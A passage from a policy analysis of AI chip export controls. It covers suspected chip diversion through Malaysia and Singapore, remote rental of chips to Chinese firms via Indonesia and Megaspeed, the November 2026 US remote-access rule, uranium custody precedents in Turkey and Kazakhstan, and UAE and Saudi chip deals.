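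Half of the total comes from the American case against Super Micro employees, and Epoch does not say where the intermediary company in that case was based. American prosecutors have alleged other schemes that ran through Malaysia and Singapore. The two countries' true share could therefore be anywhere from a small fraction to well over half. The published evidence does not support claims that most smuggled chips pass through Malaysia.

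If each server held eight chips, a common arrangement, customs officers seized 576 chips at the airport. Epoch's median estimate of the traffic in 2025 alone is 280,000 chips, almost 500 times as many.

### The trade agreement with the United States

Malaysia and the United States signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* on 26 October 2025. Article 5.2 would commit Malaysia to align with America's unilateral export controls and to help restrict its nationals' dealings with parties on American blacklists, including the Entity List. The US trade representative's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, describes this more mildly as "cooperating on export controls and investment security".

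Critics in Malaysia saw this as the end of non-alignment. The trade ministry replied that the agreement fully safeguarded Malaysia's sovereignty and policy autonomy, and called it a measured response to American tariffs, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025).

The agreement was still unratified in June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). In July, Johari promised to assess it and consult members of parliament before the government decided whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). But Malaysia was already trying to use the agreement to bargain. On 1 December, facing a possible American tariff of 28 per cent, the government asked Washington to consider Malaysia's commitments under the agreement,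 according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026).

Malaysian ministers say they enforce Malaysian law, and that companies that want American chips must also meet American conditions. This position is coherent, because the permit rule predates the trade agreement by three months and Malaysia can inspect a suspicious shipment without endorsing America's reasons for keeping chips from China. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said that Malaysia received no formal request from Singapore or the United States about Megaspeed, and would cooperate if it did.

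The distinction is smaller than it sounds, because the Malaysian permit already requires an American re-export licence, and Article 5.2 would reduce it further. If Malaysia ratified the agreement, it would find it hard to justify a rule that applies only to weapons when the American controls also cover commercial sales to China. It would also be adopting a denial regime against China, whose AI organisation it helped to found, and this would weaken any claim to be a neutral verifier.

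### Will, law or capacity

Singapore has shown it is willing and able to prosecute. It charged its first suspects without a request from Washington and before Malaysia's police had opened their investigation. Prosecution is still difficult because American companies and agencies hold much of the evidence and fraud law covers only dishonest buyers.

Malaysia's enforcement capacity is limited. By November 2026 the police had been investigating for 19 months without announcing a result, and the home minister described the inquiries as "layered" and highly complex. The ministry had already acknowledged trouble with customs data and with coordination between agencies. That may be why the trade minister ruled out investigating one company while the police were looking into diversion more generally. Still, Malaysian officers have found hidden servers at least once, and even with a larger customs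 service, the law would leave too much to the exporter.

The law is the more immediate obstacle. Even a diligent Malaysian official has no register of imported chips to consult, and may be unable to require a permit for a commercial sale to China. The government could close both gaps. It adopted the American technical definitions in a single directive, so the narrow conditions for requiring a permit were probably not the result of poor drafting. The catch-all clause, already in force, let the ministry respond to Washington quickly without declaring a general policy against selling chips to China.

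The reluctance to go further has an economic basis. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, and strict controls could drive some of that business away. But lax controls have also become costly. Banking executives said that lenders had put about half of the financing deals for new data centres on hold, and one said that no lender would deal with a company once the United States began to investigate it. YTL Power, whose data-centre business may have been exposed to Megaspeed, lost 5.5 billion ringgit in market value within a week. Those losses may give a government that has staked so much on data centres a stronger reason to change the law than another request from Washington would.

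## Indonesia, Megaspeed and the renting of AI chips to Chinese firms

Malaysia's data centres can serve customers in China without any smuggling, because those customers can use the chips remotely. Until November 2026, American export controls mostly did not restrict remote access, and much of South-East Asia's data-centre boom came to depend on it.

### Who owns the servers and who uses them

A rental can involve three companies. One owns the servers, another runs the building and supplies power and cooling, and the third pays for computing time. The third company's engineers in Shanghai send code and data over the internet, the chips train the model, and the trained model comes back as a file. One company may own both the servers and the building, or a middleman may rent the servers and sublet them.

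The legal opening for these rentals dates from January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. An export meant sending hardware or code abroad, or letting someone there download the code, and a customer who only used a distant machine received neither hardware nor code.

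The 2023 licence requirement for firms headquartered in China also covers chip purchases by their subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese company's Singapore office therefore needed a licence to buy a rack of Nvidia chips, but it could rent the same rack from an Indonesian telephone company without one. The end of the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether the requirement still covered subsidiaries, so BIS confirmed that it did in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to CM Trade Law (2026). Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that Beijing criticised the guidance, though lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new curb.

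### 2,300 chips in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal traced one such arrangement in 2025. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a server manufacturer in Silicon Valley. Aivres then sold 32 server racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, according to PC Gamer's summary of the investigation. Each rack holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so Indosat acquired about 2,300 chips and paid roughly $43,000 per chip, including the rest of the equipment.

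Indosat bought the racks after securing a customer for them, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. PC Gamer described the chips as making their way to China, but Tom's Hardware reported that a company in Jakarta operated them and that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal.

The deal's closest link to a blacklisted company was on the American side. Inspur, a Chinese firm that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owned a third of Aivres's parent company. Indosat was an ordinary commercial buyer with a paying tenant. Indonesia was hardly a leakage point in the legal sense, since American law did not forbid the service. But INF Tech still obtained computing power that the controls were meant to deny Chinese developers.

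### Megaspeed and Alibaba's prepayment

Megaspeed did similar business on a much larger scale and through a more complicated set of companies. According to the Reuters report *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (AsiaOne, 2026), it was founded in 2015 as a Singapore company called 7Road International, took its present name in March 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November. Alice Huang, who controlled the company and later ran it, transferred her ownership to another Singapore company, Swiftdata, in late 2023. Megaspeed has three subsidiaries in Malaysia and others in Thailand, Indonesia, Australia and the United States.

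The Chinese customer was Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid Megaspeed and other firms about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in South-East Asia, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. In return, the firms pledged some of their assets to Apex as security. The same person said such prepayments were common between data-centre companies and their customers.

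Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries, pledged its entire business to Apex, according to the Financial Times. Speedmatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit, or about $2.2 billion, at the end of 2024. Alibaba had paid so much in advance that it was close to being the financier of the machines it rented, but the pledge did not make it their owner. Apex would probably have needed an American licence to seize the servers, because it was a Chinese company's subsidiary and the chips were controlled.

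Megaspeed is suspected of renting chips to Alibaba and of sending chips to China without a licence. The renting was generally lawful before November 2026. Unlicensed shipments would have been illegal, and American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed made any. In June 2025 they inspected the company's premises with Singaporean officials, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

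On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex, Swiftdata and four Malaysian and Thai companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing goods. No authority has found that Megaspeed broke the rules, and the company says its business is legitimate and lawful. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to pursue every legal avenue.

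Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, and are now also investigating six people linked to the company. After the listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around American export controls.

### The rule of November 2026

By then Washington had changed the law on renting AI chips. It released an interim final rule on 16 November, which took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for a BIS rule. The government did not invite comments beforehand, but the public can send them until 19 January 2027.

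The first main part controls how data centres worldwide use chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the companies are based elsewhere but their ultimate parent is in one of these places.

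The control continues after delivery. If a Malaysian company buys chips to serve local banks and moves them to a Chinese customer a year later, the change of use can itself require a licence. An operator also cannot stay under the threshold just by splitting a customer's work between two buildings, because the rule counts data centres together if their networks let them share work as one system.

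Data centres that already provided significant computing power to such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The US government cannot easily remove servers already installed in Johor, so its main threat is to withhold future shipments.

The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the customers are. The US government considers these five countries to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the supplier reports the transactions. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly. An American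 cloud company in Johor can therefore import chips more easily than a Malaysian one. The exclusion does not extend to the worldwide control, which still applies if the American company rents enough of the chips to Alibaba.

The rule also restored older licence requirements for many other countries, including some in the Gulf. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show customers. That exemption is valuable to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which run very large recommendation systems.

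### How many chips count as significant

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Many chips can work at several lengths, and the highest result counts.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The law firm Perkins Coie equated an AI Diffusion Rule quota of 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which works out to the same score per chip. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 chips.

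Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. According to Nvidia's specifications, the chips in Indosat's racks perform about 10,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and those in the later GB300 racks perform about 15,000 trillion.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Chips needed to reach 12 million | Equivalent in 72-chip racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | Sold in smaller servers |
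| Blackwell, in a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 300 | Just over 4 |
| Blackwell Ultra, in a GB300 rack | 60,000 | 200 | Just under 3 |

INF Tech's 2,300 chips come to about 92 million units, nearly eight times the threshold. Indosat needs a licence by February if it still rents all of them to INF Tech.

This is a low threshold for a modern data centre. A 200-megawatt site might hold around 100,000 GB300 chips, and its operator would reach the threshold by renting 0.2 per cent of them to Chinese companies. But a start-up that rents a few dozen chips to adapt an existing model could stay well below it if the data centre's other Chinese customers were also small.

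### Projects and lenders

Bankers put Malaysian deals on hold in mid-November, before the rule began, and expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington, Teoh reported. They worried about supply as well as demand, because a data centre that cannot import chips has no computing power to sell.

Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of approved investment in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen".

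That estimate came from one unnamed person, and some of the capacity may never have been firmly planned. The same source said that operators reserve large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, and may profit even if they later pay a penalty for not using it. The centres that serve social media and online shopping have better prospects than those built to train models.

Within days of the blacklisting, Malaysia's trade ministry had the national investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host the seven listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This appears to go further than American law, since the Entity List restricts supplies of controlled goods, which do not include leases of floor space.

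### Indonesia's position

Indonesia has less data-centre capacity at stake than Malaysia, but that capacity was about to grow. Fortune (2026) reported in August that demand in Indonesia was well ahead of supply, and that ByteDance and Alibaba Cloud were among the companies adding data-centre capacity in Jakarta.

Indosat also plans the largest project at stake, a platform called Zankore that would eventually reach one gigawatt. The Qatari group Ooredoo is the lead investor, and Nvidia and Nokia are technology partners. The first 200 megawatts, using GB300 racks, are due in the first half of 2027, according to w.media's *Indosat, Ooredoo, Nokia & NVIDIA partner to build 1GW AI factory*. Because its lead investor is not American, Zankore probably cannot use the exclusion for US-headquartered buyers and would need licences for its chips even if it never accepted a Chinese customer.

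The Indonesian government has little to bargain with in the chip industry itself. Juwita (2026) reported in *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says* that in July a deputy minister described the country as "nowhere" in that supply chain and complained that others were weaponising technological chokepoints. Indonesia's founding membership of WAICO is unlikely to help it in Washington.

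Indonesia had already made some concessions in trade talks with the United States. Their joint statement of July 2025, which provided for a 19 per cent American tariff on Indonesian goods, also included a promise to cooperate on export controls. That was a much looser commitment than Malaysia's undertaking to align with American controls.

Jakarta has so far avoided a confrontation over the rule. By 19 November the government was reviewing the rule's effects, while analysts warned of damage to investment and operations, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). On 27 November the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the government had prepared three measures in response, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Four days later, Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026)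 reported that the United States was ready to set up secure AI export cooperation with Indonesia. Such an arrangement would let Washington offer licences in exchange for safeguards. It had much less to offer before 19 November, because Indonesian companies could generally buy the chips without a licence.

### A closed gap or a penalty on bystanders

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI. If Washington wants to limit how much computing power Chinese developers can use to train models, it makes little difference whether the chips are in Jakarta or Shanghai, and controlling only who possesses the chips mostly changes where Chinese companies do their work.

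Renting leaves the United States with more influence than smuggling does. Inspectors can reach a server in Malaysia, and its owner, who wants more chips, has reason to cooperate and can cut off a customer overnight. But this influence matters only if someone is prepared to use it, and under the old rules there was usually no legal reason to cut off INF Tech or Alibaba.

Opponents can object that Chinese customers will turn to Chinese chips instead, which would give Huawei and other manufacturers the revenue and users they need to improve. Data centres in South-East Asia might then install Chinese hardware to keep their tenants. The risk depends on whether Chinese manufacturers can make enough chips to export while demand at home is so high. BIS warned companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American rules, which makes the switch risky for any operator that still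 wants to buy from Nvidia.

American policy is not entirely consistent either. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing some exports of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company might now obtain a licensed H200 at home, while a Malaysian data centre would also need a licence to import the chip and rent it to that company on any scale.

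The fairness objection is strongest against the licence requirement for the five countries. The worldwide control applies to a particular kind of business, and an operator can avoid it by turning away Chinese customers. A Brazilian or Indonesian company with no Chinese customers still needs a licence because of where it is, while its American competitor does not. Without smuggling estimates for each transit country, outsiders cannot test the claim that these five are unusually risky. Singapore is on the list even though it belongs to Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration the same month, both of which align it more closely with Washington.

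The companies involved also have reason to worry about past projects. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that Chinese companies used remotely. Indosat and others relied on a published American position that had stood since 2009. Governments that allowed the business could also face penalties. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements.

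### Who the tenant really is

Data centres and chip exporters must now perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, according to the rule's text as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Operators know how much computing power they have sold because they bill for it, but finding out who ultimately receives it is harder.

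If a data centre operator in Johor had looked up Speedmatrix in the company register, it would have traced the firm to Megaspeed and then Swiftdata, both in Singapore, without finding a Chinese address. To find Alibaba, the operator would have had to ask who Speedmatrix's customers were, and Malaysian regulations did not oblige anyone to answer. The most useful public document would have been a debt filing, since Malaysian corporate records show that Apex holds a security interest in Speedmatrix. A lender would routinely look for such a filing, but a landlord might not.

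Companies can also move their headquarters. Many Chinese companies have opened offices in Singapore to reduce their exposure to tensions with the United States, a practice known as "Singapore-washing". If the founders move the head office as well and no Chinese company owns the shares, it is debatable whether the business is still headquartered in China, although its engineers and customers may all be there.

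Nvidia had already tried a private version of these checks. It requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. Megaspeed was one of those partners for a year and a half before Nvidia stopped selling to it. A supplier that depends on its customers for both sales and information has little incentive to question them closely. The new rule creates a similar problem because liability depends on what the exporter knows. American regulations count deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which gives exporters a reason to ask, but a well-prepared false answer may still protect them.

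Singapore's authorities can consult a central register, closed to the public, in which companies must report who controls them. Police there and in Malaysia can also obtain bank records, which might show a Chinese company paying for capacity through an intermediary. Even so, Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed has lasted 21 months without a published conclusion.

Malaysia could extend its proposed data-centre register to include the names of tenants and their paying customers. Officials could then check these names against operators' bills and bank transfers. For now, though, the United States would be the first to ask for the list, and Chinese customers would know that before signing a lease.

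## Turkey and Kazakhstan as keepers of enriched uranium

Data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia host chips for customers, and the United States and China have never agreed what those chips may be used for. Two nuclear plans called for a middle power to store enriched uranium on terms agreed in advance. In 2010 Turkey offered to hold part of Iran's stock while Iran waited for reactor fuel, but the plan failed within a month. Kazakhstan has stored uranium for the IAEA since 2019. Neither country is strictly non-aligned, since Turkey belongs to NATO and Kazakhstan to a Russian-led military alliance.

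### A swap for reactor fuel

The Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States had supplied, made medical isotopes and was about to run out of fuel. It needed uranium enriched to about 20 per cent. Most of Iran's stock was low-enriched uranium at about 3.5 per cent, and weapons generally need about 90 per cent.

In October 2009 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed that Iran send uranium to Russia for further enrichment and that France turn it into fuel. The United States, Russia and France accepted, according to his successor's *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* (2010). Iran agreed in principle to send 1,200 kg in one batch, but then demanded "100 percent guarantees" that the fuel would arrive. It wanted to make the exchange on its own soil or in small batches, according to Crail's *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran*. ElBaradei suggested leaving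 the uranium in escrow in Turkey, where a third party would hold it until Iran received the fuel.

President Lula of Brazil and Prime Minister Erdoğan of Turkey revived this idea in Tehran, where the three countries' foreign ministers signed a declaration on 17 May 2010. Under the *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2010), Iran would first conclude a written agreement with the "Vienna Group" of the United States, Russia, France and the IAEA. Iran would then deposit 1,200 kg of enriched uranium in Turkey within a month, and the group would deliver 120 kg of fuel within a year. The uranium would remain Iran's property, and both Iran and the IAEA could post observers. If the other parties did not respect the terms, Turkey would return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally" at Iran's request.

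Iran had made a real concession by agreeing to part with the uranium before it received any fuel.

### What Washington had asked for

Brazil thought it had delivered what the United States wanted. On 20 April President Obama had written to Lula that the export of 1,200 kg of enriched uranium would build confidence, and had urged Brazil to press Iran to accept escrow in Turkey. Celso Amorim, Brazil's foreign minister, said his country had followed the October proposal "without any leeway". An American official replied that the letter "was not intended to lay out a comprehensive position" and that nobody had asked Brazil and Turkey to negotiate for the Vienna Group. Diehl, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says Obama had also written that he would continue to pursue sanctions.

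One American objection was that Iran's stock of enriched uranium had grown. A French spokesman put it at about 1,600 kg in October and 2,000 to 2,400 kg by May. With further enrichment, 1,200 kg would make about one weapon. The October plan to deposit that amount would have left Iran with roughly 400 kg, too little for a bomb. By May, the same deposit could have left it with as much as 1,200 kg.

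Iran had also begun enriching uranium to 20 per cent in February, which leaves less work to reach weapons grade. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said then that Iran would stop if it received reactor fuel. On the day of the declaration he said the enrichment would continue.

The first objection is hard to reconcile with Obama's letter, which endorsed the figure of 1,200 kg after much of the growth had already happened. Salehi's statement was new and a better reason to hesitate, because Iran had justified the 20 per cent enrichment by its need for reactor fuel. Amorim complained that nobody had made stopping this enrichment a condition. American officials said they had raised the matter with Brazil, whose UN ambassador had asked Iran's foreign minister about it at a dinner on 7 May. Brazil and Turkey had Obama's letter supporting the idea, but no list of the terms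 on which Washington would accept it.

France, Russia and the United States then sent the IAEA identical papers listing their concerns, the IAEA (2010) confirmed. MR Online's *A Lesson in Bad Faith* reproduces all nine. Several concerned Turkey's part in the plan:

- The IAEA's proposal had given the agency "custody" of the uranium throughout, whereas the declaration called it Iran's "property".
- Iran could decide on its own that the others had broken the terms and demand the uranium back.
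- The declaration set no final date for the uranium to leave Iran.
- It did not specify what would happen to the uranium once Iran had its fuel.

The article, which is hostile to the three governments, argues that a depositor normally keeps ownership of goods in escrow. That fairly answers the complaint about property, but the return clause was a bigger problem because, in a crisis, Turkey would have had to break its promise to Iran or send back enough uranium for a bomb.

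### The brokers vote no

Brazil and Turkey had expected the declaration to stop new sanctions, but the Council's permanent members circulated a draft sanctions resolution the day after the signing. Diehl reports that Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, later called the swap a "transparent ploy to avoid Security Council action".

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1929 on 9 June 2010 by 12 votes to two, with Brazil and Turkey against and Lebanon abstaining. It tightened limits on Iran's arms imports, missile work and banking, and provided for cargo inspections. According to the record of the Council's *6335th meeting* (2010), the Vienna Group's reply to Iran had arrived only hours before the vote. Turkey's ambassador said that the reply's timing and negative content had "a determining effect" on his country's vote. Susan Rice, the American ambassador, acknowledged Brazil and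 Turkey's good intentions but said the reactor plan did not address the fundamental concerns about Iran's nuclear programme.

Amorim later said Brazil had to vote no to keep its credibility. The vote probably did preserve it in Tehran, since Iran wanted both countries to stay in the talks. Brazil also had commercial interests in Iran and had sent a delegation of more than 80 businessmen there in April. Such ties help a broker gain access, but Diehl cites Brazilian critics who thought their government had taken Iran's side and lost the chance to appear neutral.

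Even a neutral broker could not have supplied the fuel, because only France and Argentina could make it, and the plan relied on France. Russia's foreign minister had welcomed the declaration, but Russia signed the list of concerns and voted for the sanctions.

### The fuel bank

Kazakhstan's uranium is instead meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could later produce material for weapons. A country may want such a plant if it fears its suppliers will cut it off for political reasons. In December 2010 the IAEA's board approved a reserve from which a country in that position could buy fuel. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, offered to host the reserve in July 2011.

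The reserve can hold 90 tonnes of uranium enriched to no more than 4.95 per cent. According to the IAEA, that is enough for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, which can power a large city for three years. The uranium is stored in up to 60 cylinders in an 880-square-metre warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in north-eastern Kazakhstan. Two shipments in late 2019 filled the warehouse.

NS Energy reports that donors gave $150 million, enough to cover the reserve's first ten years of operation. The donors were the Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American non-profit), the United States, the EU, Norway, Kuwait, Kazakhstan and the UAE. The UAE had an interest in such a reserve because it had renounced enrichment.

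The August 2015 host-state agreement, printed in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), gives the IAEA legal ownership and control of the uranium. Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate it, and its courts cannot seize it. The agency can take the uranium out of the country despite any Kazakh export ban, but must give 90 days' notice. The IAEA's director general decides who may enter the store, with exceptions for Kazakh safety inspectors, the plant's staff and emergencies. The plant must record each such visit and report it to the agency.

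Kazakh law otherwise applies, and Kazakhstan licenses the operator and guards the site. It also pays for electricity, heating and local staff, and charges the IAEA one euro a year for storage. The IAEA pays for the uranium, the cylinders and the shipping. If one side's breach ends the agreement, that side pays to move the bank abroad. Three arbitrators settle any dispute the parties cannot resolve by negotiation, and the president of the International Court of Justice appoints the arbitrators if the parties fail to. The first term ends on 31 January 2027 and renews for ten years unless one side gave notice a year before.

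Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency also needed its neighbours' help. It signed a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015 and later one with China. Both countries sent representatives to the signing of the host-state agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*.

TASS's *International Atomic Energy Agency selects Kazakhstan for storing uranium* reports that a buyer must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA in force and no unresolved safeguards issues. The buyer must also have suffered an exceptional disruption and been unable to get fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*.

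No country appears to have drawn on the bank, but a reserve can serve its purpose by reassuring governments without supplying any of them. Nobody yet knows, though, whether Russia or China would let a shipment through to a country it was in a dispute with.

### Why Kazakhstan's task was easier

Under the host-state agreement, the IAEA owns the uranium in Kazakhstan and decides who can buy it, using conditions its board approved in advance. Kazakhstan does not have to make that decision, and a buyer who was refused would have to complain to the IAEA. Turkey, by contrast, would have faced an owner entitled to demand its uranium back and three governments determined to prevent its return.

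It also helped that low-enriched uranium can be stored safely for a long time, as the project's head told Kazakh reporters, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Assures Kazakh Public Uranium Bank Will Be Safe, Secure Facility*. This explains how Kazakhstan can afford to charge a euro a year, but not why Turkey's plan failed, since Turkey would have had the same advantage.

The IAEA could easily take ownership of the uranium in Kazakhstan because donors paid for it and no government had to surrender its own. Iran would have lost much of its bargaining power if it had surrendered its uranium. It also could not have bought from the fuel bank in Kazakhstan, because it had unresolved safeguards issues.

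Chapple's *Project Sapphire* reports that in 2026 Kazakhstan offered to take Iranian uranium as part of a possible peace deal between Iran and the United States. Before American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, far closer to weapons grade than anything in the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan. A good record as a host is not enough by itself to persuade an owner to hand over its stock. Oil Price's *Who Would Take Iran's Uranium?* reported in June 2026 that Iran was reluctant to give up material it saw as leverage, and that the plan also faced public opposition in Kazakhstan.

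### Chips in the warehouse

The closest equivalent for AI would be an agreement between the United States and China to lock away surplus chips in a third country. Inspectors could count and seal the chips much as they do uranium cylinders. But uranium is still useful after ten years in storage, while AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. At Indosat's price of roughly $43,000 per chip, 100,000 chips would cost $4.3 billion. If they stayed useful for five years, storage would waste about $860 million each year. Both powers would therefore want to hand over their oldest chips, and the threat to withhold the stored chips would weaken every year.

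A fixed quantity would also be a poor basis for such an agreement. Iran's stock grew so quickly that the 1,200 kg went from three-quarters of the total to perhaps half in about seven months. The world's stock of AI chips is probably growing at least as fast, so limiting the number of chips each party keeps in use would work better than specifying how many it must deposit.

An international body could instead run a "compute bank", a data centre that sold computing time to countries whose suppliers had cut them off. This would be much more expensive than storing uranium. If 100,000 chips drew 150 megawatts, electricity at six cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about $79 million a year. The fuel bank's entire $150 million would pay for less than two years of electricity, with nothing left to buy or replace chips.

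Legal ownership would also bring less independence than it does for the fuel bank, because American export rules would still apply to the body's chips and the host could not exempt them. Under the rule of November 2026, the body would need an American licence to provide Chinese companies with significant computing power. The fuel bank needed its neighbours to agree to transit, but a compute bank would repeatedly need the chip suppliers' consent for replacements, spare parts and software.

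Nobody can use the uranium in Kazakhstan until a cylinder leaves the warehouse, and guards can see when that happens. A customer on another continent can use a chip without moving it from its rack, so a custodian of chips would have to control user accounts and read records of what the machines were doing, as American supervisors had to do with India's Cray. Immunities like those in the Kazakh arrangement could make this harder to check, because the host's own officials would need the international body's permission to inspect the computers.

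Because customers would use a compute bank remotely, its operator could cut one off halfway through training a model, whereas the IAEA cannot easily take back fuel that is already in a buyer's reactor. But the operator could not recall a finished model that the customer had already downloaded.

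## The UAE and Saudi Arabia as hosts of American AI chips

The UAE gave up uranium enrichment in 2009 in exchange for American nuclear equipment, and since 2024 it has made a series of similar bargains for AI chips. It has promised to distance itself from Chinese technology, invested in the United States and invited American companies to run much of the hardware. Saudi Arabia wants the same chips but has to apply for them one licence at a time.

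### Microsoft and the Chinese equipment

The Emirati plans centre on G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, and in January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting it. The group sold its Chinese investments and began removing Chinese hardware from its data centres.

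In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. G42 agreed to remove the Chinese equipment, run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud and follow security rules that the companies had worked out with both governments. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board. He said that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could take it to arbitration in London and impose financial penalties.

This made a private company the main inspector. Microsoft was well placed to see what equipment G42 was running, and servers and network switches are easy to identify. But Microsoft was also G42's shareholder and supplier, so a public finding against G42 would have cost it money. Even after the deal, the State Department hinted at concern about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf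 AI a Lifeline* (2026).

### Half a million chips a year

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, days after his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The two governments announced a technology framework and a 5-gigawatt AI campus that G42 would build with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE.

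According to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, the framework reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A fifth were for G42, and most of the rest would go to American companies operating in the UAE. The total was far above the Diffusion Rule's basic limit for the country. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 chips, so the quota could have filled the whole campus in five years.

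In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It also promised to match its domestic spending on AI infrastructure with investment in the United States.

Officials can count the investments, but "AI ties" could mean anything from a Huawei server to a joint research project. The two governments were responsible for checking, and both wanted the project to succeed. Their working group first met in March 2026, ten months after the announcement.

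### Licences with conditions

The chips still needed licences under the framework, and the Commerce Department approved few at first. In November 2025 it authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Each allotment would need about 70 megawatts by the Middle East Institute's ratio, or 100 megawatts according to Just Security. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years.

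Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. The Middle East Institute, which supported the sales, urged the department to publish them because other companies could not plan for rules they had not seen. Outsiders also could not judge whether the buyers were complying.

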